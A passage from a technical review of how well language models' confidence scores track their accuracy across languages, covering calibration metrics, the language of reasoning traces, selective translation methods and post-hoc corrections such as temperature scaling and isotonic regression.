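| Qwen2.5 | 0.158 | 0.212 | 0.782 | 0.702 |
| Phi | 0.205 | 0.271 | 0.711 | 0.574 |
| Aya | 0.207 | 0.268 | 0.747 | 0.683 |
| Mistral | 0.239 | 0.342 | 0.738 | 0.637 |
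| Olmo3 | 0.287 | 0.272 | 0.647 | 0.564 |

The gap between English and the other languages is more consistent in discrimination than in calibration. All eight models had a higher AUROC in English, and the 95% intervals for English and the other languages overlapped only for Olmo3. Seven models had a lower ECE in English, but the intervals overlapped for Qwen3 and Phi. The exception, Olmo3, was poorly calibrated in English too.

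Some of the ECE values look too high. ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score for the same answers, because errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin and the average size of an error is never more than its root mean square. Mistral's results in Bengali have an ECE of 0.497 and a Brier score of 0.117, whose square root is 0.342. Some results for Phi and DeepSeek also exceed the limit. The calculation may have weighted nearly empty bins as heavily as full ones.

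The Brier score avoids this problem, and it supports the general finding for LLaMA3. In English, the model's Brier score was 0.176, much better than the 0.237 it would get by reporting its average accuracy as the confidence for every answer. In the other languages, its Brier score averaged 0.230, compared with 0.234 for the same constant-confidence method, so its confidence scores were barely more useful than a constant.

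The averages also include languages in which a model could hardly answer the questions. Mistral scored below the 25% expected from guessing in seven of the 14 languages. In Bengali it scored 0.1%, which suggests that it usually failed to choose an option. Zhou and colleagues advise against interpreting calibration when accuracy is at or below chance.

### Underconfidence in LLaMA3 and overconfidence in Aya

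LLaMA3 was well calibrated in English, where its average confidence was 58.8% and its accuracy 61.2%. It was underconfident in the other languages, where its confidence averaged 34.5% and its accuracy 41.2%. Aya, a model built to cover many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Its average confidence on MMMLU was 76.9%, while its accuracy was about 49%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to LLaMA3's later training being mostly in English and to Aya's developers prioritizing coverage of many languages over calibration. This explanation is plausible, but a comparison of two models isn't enough to establish it.

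LLaMA3's underconfidence may be partly an artifact of the scoring. Its average confidence was 24.0% in Japanese and 23.2% in Chinese. If the probabilities of four options add up to 100%, the highest must be at least 25%, so some of the probability must have gone to other tokens, perhaps a space or a different opening to the answer. A low score would then partly reflect uncertainty about the format. Dividing each option's probability by the total for all four would remove this effect.

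Zhou and colleagues tried two other ways of scoring LLaMA3, on 200 questions per language. English did better on every measure with both methods, but the size of the gap changed. When they scored the full text of each option, ECE was 0.201 in English and 0.270 in the other languages. When the model wrote its answer and they used the probability of the letter it wrote, ECE was 0.067 in English and 0.122 in the other languages.

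### Low calibration error in languages the model barely knows

LLaMA3's ECE of 0.08 in Yoruba was its lowest outside English, even though the model did hardly better than guessing. It was well calibrated because nearly all its confidence scores were close to the success rate of a guess. Its average confidence in Yoruba was 31.5% for correct answers and 28.7% for incorrect ones, compared with 68.0% and 44.2% in English. A system that accepted only answers with at least 50% confidence would reject 94% of the correct answers in Yoruba and 26% in English.

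The same thing happened in many more languages on Belebele, a set of reading-comprehension questions in 122 language varieties. Zhou and colleagues tested LLaMA3 on 400 questions in each. These are some of the results:

| Language | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.8% | 0.040 | 0.879 |
| German | 86.8% | 0.134 | 0.723 |
| Swahili | 67.0% | 0.081 | 0.750 |
| Japanese | 66.5% | 0.299 | 0.733 |
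| Tsonga | 34.0% | 0.034 | 0.625 |
| Lao | 32.5% | 0.021 | 0.595 |

Lao had the lowest ECE of all, although the model's answers in Japanese were right twice as often and its scores ranked them better.

### What happens after a reasoning trace

Zhou and colleagues had a model reason in only one of their tests, in which LLaMA3 solved 250 school maths problems in each of eight languages. The answers were numbers, so this isn't a multiple-choice result. Accuracy was 65.6% in English and averaged 42.1% in the other languages. The ECE depended heavily on the type of score:

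| Confidence score | ECE, English | ECE, other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.189 | 0.429 |
| Average margin between the two likeliest tokens | 0.159 | 0.411 |
| Stated confidence | 0.128 | 0.238 |
| P(True) | 0.110 | 0.126 |

The average token probability hardly changed with the language, although accuracy fell from 65.6% in English to 14.0% in Bengali. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, the average probability equals accuracy plus expected calibration error (ECE), which is between 84% and 87% in all eight languages. Token probability mostly measures how predictable the text is, and a model can write a fluent solution that is wrong.

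P(True) adjusted much better. Its ECE was 0.110 in English and 0.122 in Bengali, so its average must have been at least 54% in English and at most 27% in Bengali. This drop suggests that the model could tell that many of its Bengali solutions were wrong. Zhou and colleagues dismiss the result as an effect of the checking prompt, which was in English for every language. That explanation is less likely, because if the English prompt had determined the score regardless of the answer, the score would have stayed high in Bengali and the ECE would have risen sharply. One model and 250 problems per language aren't enough to recommend P(True) in general, but it is worth testing whether the result holds for multiple-choice questions.

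### General knowledge and local knowledge

*MLINGCONF* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared token probability, P(True) and stated confidence in English, Chinese, Japanese, French and Thai, using four sets of general questions on trivia, science, common sense and maths. It didn't compare reasoned answers with direct ones, so it doesn't show how reasoning affected the scores.

For GPT-3.5, the average ECE was 0.230 in English and between 0.297 and 0.411 in the other languages. The average AUROC was 0.687 in English and between 0.679 and 0.708 elsewhere. Xue and colleagues conclude that calibration depends on the language and discrimination mostly doesn't. Zhou and colleagues found a large gap in discrimination, even though both groups tested Llama 3.1 8B. The type of score explains part of the disagreement, as Llama's results on CommonsenseQA, the multiple-choice set, show:

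| | English | Chinese | Japanese | French | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability: ECE | 0.136 | 0.363 | 0.301 | 0.197 | 0.422 |
| Token probability: AUROC | 0.781 | 0.649 | 0.757 | 0.661 | 0.777 |
| P(True): ECE | 0.340 | 0.368 | 0.403 | 0.277 | 0.299 |
| P(True): AUROC | 0.563 | 0.642 | 0.666 | 0.593 | 0.581 |
| Stated confidence: ECE | 0.282 | 0.288 | 0.379 | 0.240 | 0.372 |
| Stated confidence: AUROC | 0.624 | 0.546 | 0.611 | 0.580 | 0.719 |

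English was the best language on both measures only with token probability, the kind of score that Zhou and colleagues used in their main comparison. With P(True), English had the lowest AUROC of the five languages. Averaging the three methods hides this difference, so a developer has to measure the gap between languages for the specific score they use.

English also lost its advantage on questions about a particular culture. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions about the society, history and geography of places where people speak each language, and kept 857 after checking the translations. Questions about Japan, for example, got the most accurate answers and the most reliable confidence when asked in Japanese. The researchers recommend identifying the culture a question concerns and asking it in that culture's language.

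This result helps explain the gap in general, because Japanese script, grammar and distance from English are the same whether a question is about Japan or chemistry. Something else must have made the scores more reliable, most likely the model's Japanese training text on the subject. However, accuracy improved along with confidence, so the better scores may just reflect better knowledge.

### How much of the gap is lower accuracy?

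A model that knows less in a language could still be well calibrated there if its confidence fell as much as its accuracy. *On the Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2023) is an early measurement of calibration across languages. The study came out in a journal in 2026, but the newest of its five models is LLaMA 2 7B. Yang and colleagues trained each model on English questions about short passages and tested it on the same 1,190 questions in 12 languages. The models answered directly, without reasoning.

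Accuracy averaged 67.5% in English and 44.1% in the other languages, while ECE averaged 0.073 in English and 0.180 in the others. Mainly because ECE in English was so low, it was 145% higher in the other languages, while the error rate was only 70% higher, a contrast that Yang and colleagues emphasize. In absolute terms, accuracy was 23 percentage points lower in the other languages and ECE was 11 points higher. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence was about 13 points lower, a little over half the drop in accuracy. Du and colleagues found about the same proportion in much newer models.

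Lower accuracy may explain most of the gap in discrimination between English and other languages in some models, because it means that more of the correct answers are lucky guesses, which lower AUROC. For LLaMA3 on MMMLU, the highest AUROC possible for a model that either knows an answer or guesses blindly is about 0.89 at its English accuracy and 0.76 at its average accuracy in other languages. That is a drop of 0.13, compared with a drop of 0.16 in its actual AUROC. For Aya, the limit drops by 0.08 and the actual AUROC by 0.06. These limits are only rough estimates.

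### Training data and instruction tuning

The most obvious reason for a model to know less in a language is that there is less text in that language. On Belebele, Zhou and colleagues measured each language's resources by its share of web pages, which had a rank correlation across languages of −0.59 with LLaMA3's Brier score and 0.66 with its AUROC. Brier score and AUROC both depend on accuracy, so the correlations can't show whether more text makes confidence more reliable other than by raising accuracy.

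A comparison within one model family is a little more informative. Qwen2.5's training text covered 29 languages and Qwen3's covered 119. Between the two models, the gap in ECE between English and other languages fell from 0.055 to 0.016, while the gap in AUROC went from 0.081 to 0.089. Training on more languages may have improved calibration without improving discrimination, but the models differ in many other ways, including the amount of training text, which doubled.

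Yang and colleagues varied the training languages, but only in the last stage of training. When they trained XLM-R, an older multilingual model, on the English part of the TyDiQA question set, its ECE was 0.073 in English and averaged 0.164 over all nine languages. Training it on all nine changed these values to 0.114 and 0.128. Most of the gap disappeared, partly because calibration in English became worse. Average accuracy also rose from 36% to 66%, so the experiment shows that training data matters but doesn't separate its effect on confidence from its effect on knowledge.

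*Instruction tuning*, the stage in which a model learns to follow requests, can raise confidence without adding knowledge. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tested three models before and after tuning them on data in high-resource languages. The models didn't reason, and the researchers scored each option by its likelihood. These are average results over the 42 languages of GlobalMMLU, a multilingual exam set, for one of the tuning datasets:

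| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 32.6% | 35.9% | 0.051 | 0.185 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.4% | 39.1% | 0.041 | 0.066 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1% | 44.0% | 0.023 | 0.073 |

In Yoruba, which was absent from the tuning data, confidence rose while accuracy stayed the same. Since the base model and the questions didn't change, this is good evidence that tuning in one language can cause overconfidence in another. It doesn't fully explain the gap, because calibration also got worse in English. The effect also varied. On a second question set with up to ten options, Mistral's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.129 with the same tuning data.

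Zhou and colleagues got better calibrated scores for languages other than English from earlier layers of the network than from the final layer. They suspect that English-heavy training adapted the final layer too closely to English.

### Script, tokenization and distance from English

Confidence distinguishes correct from incorrect answers less well in non-Latin-script languages for LLaMA3, but not for Aya. Zhou and colleagues' averages by script count Swahili and Yoruba as non-Latin, though both use the Latin alphabet. Moving these two to the Latin group and excluding English gives LLaMA3 an average AUROC of 0.671 for Latin-script languages and 0.594 for the others, compared with 0.680 and 0.685 for Aya. LLaMA3 was also less accurate in the non-Latin group (37% against 44%), which could explain much of its AUROC gap.

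A cleaner test of script is to write the same questions in the same language in two alphabets. Galyukshev and Alimova (2026) did this for four Turkic languages in *Processing Inconsistency Predicts Language Competence*, as part of a study of 11 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They measured accuracy, not calibration. Accuracy on Kazakh questions was 7.6 percentage points higher in Cyrillic than in Latin script, perhaps because the models could draw on their knowledge of Russian. The difference was below three points for Uzbek and Crimean Tatar, and almost zero for Uyghur. Only the Kazakh difference was statistically significant (p = 0.038), and this is weak evidence because they made four comparisons.

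They mainly aimed to predict a model's accuracy in a language without using an answer key. They measured uncertainty from one-sentence answers, and measured accuracy separately with a prompt that asked for brief reasoning before the answer letter. Average token entropy had a −0.49 correlation with accuracy, so models tended to be more uncertain in languages where they were less accurate.

The best predictor of a model's accuracy in a language combined three quantities: how the tokenizer splits the language's words, how much entropy varies from question to question, and the model's accuracy in English and Russian. It explained 75% of the variation, with an average error of 7.7 percentage points. Without entropy it still explained 73%, so the model's uncertainty added little to the other two. Tokenization is a good sign of how accurate a model will be in a language, but it may not be the cause.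 Tokenizers are usually built from text in which common languages dominate, so the languages they split badly are also the ones with little training data.

Yang and colleagues found that calibration was strongly related both to a language's distance from English and to its share of the training text. According to *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), Ahuja and colleagues found in 2022 that calibration was worse in low-resource languages and in languages that differ more from English in structure. Neither pair of correlations shows which factor matters. Galyukshev and Alimova's results suggest that English may not be the right reference point. Among five Turkic languages in Latin script, all 11 models tended to be more accurate in those that shared more tokens with Turkish, while overlap with English made almost no difference.

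### Translation errors

Translation errors can make a model look overconfident, because a sensible answer may be marked wrong if the correct option was mistranslated. Most of the comparisons above use MMMLU. Yeom and colleagues audited 144 MMMLU items, counting each language version separately, and found major defects in 38. In 23, the options no longer matched the original choices.

Defects on that scale could account for a large part of some gaps between languages. Suppose a model answers 60% of sound questions correctly, but a quarter of the questions in one language are defective and it does no better than chance on those. Its measured accuracy would be 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 25%, or about 51%. This drop of about 9 percentage points is roughly the difference between LLaMA3's accuracy in English and in French. But the audit covered only 24 items per language, and not every major defect makes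 a question unanswerable.

Translation can't fully explain the gap, because it also appears where translations are good or absent. Xue and colleagues found worse calibration outside English in most comparisons, even though linguists approved at least 94% of the translations they checked. The questions in TyDiQA were written by speakers of each language, not translated, yet when XLM-R was trained only on English, its ECE over all nine languages was more than twice its ECE in English. Neither study included a human check of the questions that produced the MMMLU gaps. Rerunning the MMMLU comparisons on checked questions would show how much of the measured overconfidence comes from the models and how much from the test.

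## Which language should the model reason in?

Comparing an all-Swahili exchange with a Swahili question and an English trace shows whether writing in Swahili makes confidence less reliable. Adding a third design, in which the system translates the question first, also shows the effect of reading Swahili:

| Design | What the model reads | What it writes in its trace |
|---|---|---|
| Native reasoning | Swahili question | Swahili |
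| English reasoning | Swahili question | English |
| Translation first | English translation of the question | English |

English reasoning and translation first both produce English traces, so any difference between them comes from reading the question in Swahili. Suppose a confidence score has an AUROC of 0.60 with native reasoning, 0.70 with English reasoning and 0.72 with translation first. Then writing the trace in Swahili lowers the AUROC by 0.10, while reading the question in Swahili lowers it by only 0.02.

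The comparison with translating the question first depends on the quality of the translation. A poor translation hides how much worse the model does when it reads Swahili, while a careful one can fix a question that was badly worded in Swahili.

Models also don't always write in the language they are told to use. In the human review by Yeom and colleagues, only 61.4% of answers were in the requested language, and only 34.0% when the request was for English. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned to reason in Greek followed an instruction to think in English less than half the time. Researchers therefore have to check which language the traces are in.

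### English reasoning and the gap between languages

Alfarano and colleagues compared native-language and English reasoning on multiple-choice questions in 22 high-, mid- and low-resource languages. They used two human-curated datasets, had models of several sizes and architectures reason at length, and applied nine methods of estimating uncertainty. Some were *open-box*, which need the model's internal probabilities or states, and the others were *closed-box*, which need only its text. They did not use a language model as a judge, which avoids the kind of marking errors Yeom and colleagues found.

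Reasoning in English substantially improved the uncertainty estimates for questions in low-resource languages and closed the gap with high-resource languages. The language of the reasoning trace therefore mattered more than the language of the question. Developers can simply prompt the model to reason in English, without a translator or labeled data.

Open-box methods based on probabilities did best in smaller models, and stated confidence did best in larger ones. This fits Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning improved stated confidence more in larger models. A small model may state similarly high confidence after almost every trace, while its token probabilities still vary. In a large model, the trace may determine the answer so firmly that the probabilities add little information, as Welch and colleagues found for the answer token. Both explanations are guesses, and the size at which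 one method overtakes the other may differ between model families.

A model can be less accurate in one language than in another even when its confidence scores are equally good in both. If a model has an AUROC of 0.80 in both English and Swahili, but an accuracy of 80% in English and 50% in Swahili, Swahili speakers will get more wrong answers. If the system declines to answer when its confidence is low, they will get fewer answers.

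### Do better confidence scores mean the model understood the question?

Alfarano and colleagues infer from these results that models' comprehension of low-resource languages is largely intact and that the bottleneck is generation. The inference is natural, since only the language of the reasoning changed. But a confidence score measures whether a model is less confident when it is wrong, and this can be true even of a model that misreads many questions.

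Suppose a model answers 100 Swahili questions with four options each. It understands 60 of them and gets 54 right. It misreads the other 40 and gets 10 right by luck. Whenever it misreads a question, its English trace shows confusion, so the model gives those answers a confidence of 0.3 and all the others 0.9. The AUROC is 0.84, which is very good, although the model misread 40% of the questions.

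English reasoning could also improve the estimates by raising accuracy, because fewer of the correct answers would then be lucky guesses and the highest possible AUROC would go up. English reasoning is still useful under either explanation, but the improvement is weaker evidence about comprehension.

A more direct test is to keep the trace in English and give the model a correct translation of the question. If the model already understood the question, the translation should make little difference to its accuracy.

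### Evidence that models misread questions

Kang and colleagues ran this test. Their models already wrote their traces mostly in English, so the starting point was English reasoning. They left the original question in the prompt and began the trace with the dataset's own English version of it, introduced by "I understand the question as". These are some of the accuracies for Qwen3-4B on the science and maths parts of MMLU-ProX-Lite, a multiple-choice set with ten options, and on the easiest level of PolyMath, a set of maths problems without options:

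| Question language | MMLU-ProX-Lite | MMLU-ProX-Lite with translation | PolyMath | PolyMath with translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.0% | 78.5% | 96.5% | 95.2% |
| Spanish | 76.5% | 77.7% | 93.9% | 94.7% |
| Bengali | 74.6% | 78.2% | 83.2% | 94.4% |
| Thai | 73.9% | 78.1% | 85.1% | 92.0% |
| Telugu | 71.1% | 77.2% | 69.9% | 87.7% |
| Swahili | 53.6% | 73.5% | 29.3% | 88.0% |

They also tested whether the model reached the right answer in its trace and then lost it when writing the final response in the question's language. To do this, they took the answer from the trace instead of the response. Let $S_0$ be the accuracy with neither change, $S_U$ with the translation, $S_T$ with the answer taken from the trace, and $S_{UT}$ with both. The contribution of understanding is the average gain from adding the translation, with and without the other change:

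$$\phi_U = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(S_U - S_0) + (S_{UT} - S_T)\bigr]$$

For Swahili on MMLU-ProX-Lite, understanding accounts for 20.6 of the 24.2 percentage points separating it from German, the best language, or 85% of the gap. The 20.6 is half of [(73.5 − 53.6) + (74.7 − 53.4)]. By the same calculation, the final response accounts for 0.5 points, and the remaining 3.1 count as failures of reasoning.

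Qwen3-4B therefore misread many Swahili questions, but lost very little by reading Spanish. Across ten languages and five models, how well a model translated a language into English also had a correlation of 0.95 with its accuracy on the easy maths problems in that language, relative to the best language.

The translation might help for reasons unrelated to comprehension. It can fix a question that a person or machine translated badly into Swahili, and its English wording may be closer to problems in the training data. It also saves the model from restating the question in English, so some of what is counted as understanding here is the ability to write that restatement. But these effects are unlikely to explain most of the 59-percentage-point gain on easy maths problems.

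Models sometimes show signs of having misread a question. In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B wrote that a Swahili problem was confusing, then ignored the condition that one orange was bad and got the wrong answer. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* counts such signs in wrong answers caused by misreading easy PolyMath problems, and reports that they often appeared in the trace but not in the final response. A confidence method that uses the whole trace might therefore catch them.

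### How both findings can be true

Alfarano and colleagues use "generation" to mean writing the reasoning trace, while Kang and colleagues use it to mean writing the final response after the trace. The small effect of generation that Kang and colleagues found therefore doesn't contradict the larger effect that Alfarano and colleagues found. The traces in Kang and colleagues' experiment were already in English, so it couldn't measure how much writing a trace in Swahili hurts performance.

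Other research supports the view that writing the trace in another language does harm. Qi et al. (2025), cited by Yeom et al., found that making a model reason in the user's language can reduce its accuracy. Ovalle et al. (2025), as described in *PLURAMATH* (Hämmerl, Dementieva et al., 2026), studied 65,000 traces on questions from the multiple-choice set Global-MMLU. They found that traces in non-Latin scripts failed to support the model's own answer at least twice as often as traces in Latin script.

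Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, suggest why English might be easier for the model to write. They had three sizes of R1-Distill-Qwen solve school maths problems in 11 languages, with each trace in the language of its question, and tracked how the right answer became more likely from layer to layer. The pattern was similar in all the languages and broadly matched that of English. If the model works in a partly English form internally, an English trace may need less conversion.

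Liu and colleagues also cut the traces short at regular points and asked the model for an answer at each one. For the 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy averaged over these points was 0.75 in English and 0.38 in Swahili. But the Swahili traces were for questions also in Swahili, so the gap could come from reading Swahili, writing it, or both.

Most plausibly, small models have both problems, and how serious each one is depends on the language. "Largely intact" fairly describes Qwen3-4B's comprehension of multiple-choice questions in Spanish, Thai or Bengali, but not in Swahili. Larger models may read Swahili better, so the relative seriousness of the two problems could also depend on model size.

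The best choice also depends on whether the goal is higher accuracy or better confidence scores. English reasoning may be enough to make confidence scores equally good in every language, even where the model needs a translation to answer more questions correctly. A developer could therefore use English reasoning by default and add translation for languages where a test shows that it raises accuracy.

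### The language of the confidence prompt

For P(True), Yeom and colleagues independently varied the language of the question, the language requested for the answer, and the language of the checking prompt, which asks the model whether its answer is correct. Each could be English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Hindi, giving 216 combinations. They kept each answer fixed while changing the language of the checking prompt, so that language could affect confidence but not accuracy.

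The language of the checking prompt changed the average AUROC by at most 0.02 but the ECE by up to 0.04. French prompts gave the lowest ECE on all three sets of questions, and Korean or Chinese prompts gave the highest. Individual scores could change far more. One correct French answer had a P(True) of 1.00 when the checking prompt was in English or French, and less than 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. A system with a fixed threshold would accept or reject this answer depending only on the prompt's language.

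In every version, the model had to reply with the English word "True" or "False". Mixing languages this way may have caused some of the differences. Translating the two words would have caused other problems, because many models split the translations into several tokens and the method uses only the first token.

Answering in the same language as the question or the checking prompt raised AUROC by about 0.02 to 0.03 on two question sets without answer options, but it didn't improve calibration. On the multiple-choice set, MMMLU, the AUROC gain was four to six times smaller and might be zero. On the trivia questions, one of the two sets without options, ECE was highest for non-English questions with English answers, at 0.303, compared with at most 0.288 for the other combinations. That difference is small, but it suggests that switching to English doesn't always make confidence more reliable.

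Calibration on MMMLU was so poor that the choice of language was a secondary problem. The average Brier score was 0.377, whereas using the model's average accuracy as the confidence in every answer would have given at most 0.25.

These experiments add only limited support for the view that models misread questions. Accuracy on MMMLU differs by 19.8 percentage points between English and Hindi questions, but by only 2.6 points between the languages requested for the answer. However, the prompt told the models to write the option letter before a brief explanation, so the language of the explanation couldn't affect the letter. Translation defects probably account for some of the gap between English and Hindi questions, since reviewers found major defects in 2 of 24 English questions and in as many as 10 of 24 in Chinese and Hindi. The models also wrote no reasoning traces, so the experiment can't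 show what happens when they reason in English.

### Choosing the language for each question

Translating every question takes time and money, and many questions don't need it, although it might make a system decline questions at more similar rates across languages. *Selective translation* is meant to get most of the benefit of full translation by translating only the questions the model is likely to misread.

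Kang and colleagues trained a detector to recognize these questions from the model's first attempt. In training, a question counts as misunderstood if the model gets it wrong as asked but right with the reference translation. When the detector flags a question, the system runs the model again with a translation. On the easy PolyMath problems, translating the flagged questions, about 20% of the total, raised Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over ten languages from 81.1% to 88.0%. Translating every question gave 89.4%.

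LUAR, the method described in *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, has the model decide for itself while it is reasoning. The training works as follows:

1. The model attempts each question four times as asked and four times with a translation. Translation counts as useful if it raises the share of correct answers by at least 0.5.
2. The model learns from examples of both kinds of reasoning, including traces in which it calls a translator.
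3. In reinforcement learning, a correct answer without translation earns a reward of 1. A correct answer with translation earns 1.1 if translation was useful for that question and 0.9 if it wasn't. A wrong answer earns nothing.

After training on maths problems in Arabic, Thai and Swahili, the model also often called the translator for Yoruba and Zulu, which were not in the training data. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was 8.4 percentage points higher with LUAR than with ordinary reinforcement learning. The comparison favors LUAR because the LUAR version could use GPT-4.1 as a translator, while the other version had none.

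Asking the model whether it understood the question worked badly. The paper compares each method's decisions with the questions for which translation was actually useful, using *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognizing questions that need translation and those that don't. A coin flip scores about 50% at best. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU-ProX-Lite, asking the model after it solved the problem scored 47.8%, a detector like Kang and colleagues' scored 65.4%, and LUAR scored 76.5%. The comparison is only approximate because the paper worked out which questions needed translation separately for each trained model. Still, a model that can express confusion in its trace may be unable to report it reliably when asked.

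These methods aim to improve accuracy. Mitra and Agrawal also considered calibration in choosing between the original question, an English version and a prompt with both. They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B in nine languages, and mostly had the models choose an option without reasoning first. Their two selection methods work differently:

- **ROUTEGATE** makes a decision for each question. It runs the model on the original version and switches to the prompt with both languages if the model's confidence is low. It also switches if the model's better-calibrated intermediate layers confidently favor a different answer.
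- **SEQGATE** makes a decision for each group of languages. If the group has a high risk score, the model reasons in the original language, reasons again in English, and then reconciles the two answers.

The risk score for SEQGATE comes from a small set of questions with known answers. It is high when many questions defeat the model in every version, calibration is poor and the model is nonetheless confident:

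$$\mathrm{RI} = \mathrm{RF} \times \mathrm{ECE}_{\max} \times \left(1 - \frac{H}{\ln K}\right)$$

RF is the share of questions the model gets wrong in all three versions, $\mathrm{ECE}_{\max}$ is the highest ECE of any layer, $H$ is the average entropy over the options, and $K$ is the number of options.

The results for the low-resource group, which contains only Urdu and Yoruba, show accuracy first and ECE second:

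| Model and question set | Original | English | Both | ROUTEGATE | SEQGATE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Belebele | 44.6%, 0.124 | 44.3%, 0.128 | 44.3%, 0.141 | 55.2%, 0.077 | 69.7%, 0.113 |
| Qwen, Belebele | 46.0%, 0.094 | 85.4%, 0.065 | 81.7%, 0.093 | 71.1%, 0.132 | 83.6%, 0.084 |
| LLaMA, MMLU-ProX-Lite | 23.5%, 0.100 | 29.4%, 0.131 | 33.7%, 0.135 | 28.6%, 0.040 | 34.1%, 0.092 |
| Qwen, MMLU-ProX-Lite | 28.6%, 0.128 | 35.9%, 0.182 | 44.6%, 0.176 | 38.0%, 0.107 | 51.4%, 0.135 |

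For Qwen on Belebele, always using English was better than either selection method in both accuracy and calibration. On the harder MMLU-ProX-Lite questions, SEQGATE had the highest accuracy and ROUTEGATE the lowest ECE. Using the English version alone made both models more accurate there but less well calibrated, so a system that starts translating its questions may need to recalibrate its confidence scores.

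Much of ROUTEGATE's improvement in ECE may come from its use of better-calibrated layers rather than its choice of language. For LLaMA on MMLU-ProX-Lite, its ECE was 0.040, while the two prompts it chooses between had ECEs of 0.100 and 0.135.

LLaMA's results for English on Belebele also look wrong. Belebele has the same questions in every language, so the original language shouldn't matter when the whole input is in English. Qwen's accuracy was between 85% and 88% for all three language groups, but LLaMA's fell from 82% in the high-resource group to 44% in the low-resource one, perhaps because it often gave blank or invalid answers, as it did in an example in the paper. This makes LLaMA's large gain from SEQGATE on Belebele hard to interpret.

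### Where English reasoning may not help

Reasoning in English doesn't reliably make models more accurate. Hämmerl and colleagues tested 27 reasoning models on maths problems in 18 underrepresented languages, from Hindi and Polish to Lower Sorbian, which has about 7,000 native speakers. They compared the original prompt with an instruction to reason in English and with a machine translation of the problem into a high-resource language. Neither alternative brought consistent gains for most models. The benefit of reasoning in English also had a correlation of only 0.11 with how well a model could translate.

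This test probably understates the effect. Native speakers who read some of the traces found that most of the models they checked often switched to English without being told to, so the instruction may have changed little. Many traces also hit the 2,000-token limit before the model had finished. The results are compatible with those of Alfarano and colleagues, because confidence estimates can improve without any change in accuracy, and Hämmerl and colleagues didn't measure confidence. But the results show that a developer can't count on English reasoning to correct wrong answers.

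Questions about a particular culture are another exception. *MultiNRC* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning questions written by native speakers of French, Spanish and Chinese, reports that translation into English helped with maths but made a negligible difference on average to cultural reasoning. On Yeom and colleagues' questions about local history, geography, society and celebrities, accuracy was 60.8% when question and answer were both in the local language, 51.4% when they shared another language, and 48.5% when they were in two different languages, neither of them local. The AUROC of P(True) was slightly lower in the local language (0.797) than when question and answer shared another language (0.823). Xue and colleagues, by contrast, found that confidence was also most reliable in the local language.

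A user who can't read English can't check an English trace, and so might not notice that the model misread the question. For example, a nurse who reads only Swahili might see a confidence of 0.9 and have no way to check the reasoning behind it. Translating the trace would help, but the translation could introduce new mistakes.

It may be possible to train models to reason in the user's language without losing accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave questions in Greek to models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA. Before fine-tuning, none of 1,000 reasoning traces was in Greek. Afterwards, about 98% were in the language of the question. The best fine-tuned version was 76.5% accurate, compared with 77.2% before fine-tuning. This difference is too small to interpret, since retraining the same version with a different random seed changed its accuracy by up to 7.7 percentage points.

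The models need 2.3 to 2.5 times as many tokens per word to reason in Greek as in English. Greek also has far more training text than languages such as Yoruba. Kirouane and Petrocheilos work for the company that released the fine-tuned models. They didn't measure confidence, so a Greek user could read the reasoning but still wouldn't know how far to trust the model's score.

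## How can confidence be corrected for each language?

If a model's answers at 90% confidence in Swahili are right only 60% of the time, a developer can report 60% instead, without changing the model. Researchers call this *post-hoc calibration*. It needs a set of questions with known answers, and it changes the confidence scores but not the model's answers. The language of those questions matters because the gap between confidence and accuracy differs among languages.

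### Temperature scaling

A model computes a raw score for each option, called a *logit*, and then converts these scores into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* first divides every raw score $z_i$ by the same number $T$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the four options have scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the first option's probability is $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or 0.71. At a temperature of 2, it is $e/(e+3)$, or 0.48. The model still chooses the first option, but with less confidence. A temperature below 1 would make it more confident.

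This is the same setting that controls random sampling, but here it applies only after the model has chosen its answer, so the text stays the same.

The best temperature minimizes the average of $-\ln p$ over the questions used for fitting, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right option. If every question had the scores in the example and the model got 48% of them right, the best temperature would be about 2, because the model's confidence would then equal its accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that this single number often corrected image and document classifiers better than more complex methods. They assumed that the questions used for fitting come from the same distribution as later questions.

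Stated confidence and self-consistency come without option scores, but one can convert a confidence $p$ into log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and divide those by the temperature. A stated confidence of 0.9 has log-odds of 2.20. A temperature of 2 reduces these to 1.10, which corresponds to a corrected confidence of 0.75. This only pulls scores toward 0.5, which isn't enough if answers given 70% confidence are right 30% of the time. *Platt scaling* solves this by also adding a constant to the log-odds, so it has two numbers to fit.

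### Isotonic regression

*Isotonic regression* allows a correction of any shape, as long as a higher original score never gets a lower corrected one. Among all such corrections, it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the labeled questions.

Suppose equal numbers of answers have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and 40%, 55%, 50% and 70% of them, respectively, are right. Replacing each score with its accuracy would put the answers scored 0.8 below those scored 0.7. Isotonic regression therefore merges the two groups and gives both a confidence of 0.525.

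Merging creates ties, which can lower the AUROC. The method also needs more labeled questions than temperature scaling, because the steps would mostly reflect chance if each group had only a few.

### Why one correction for all languages can fail

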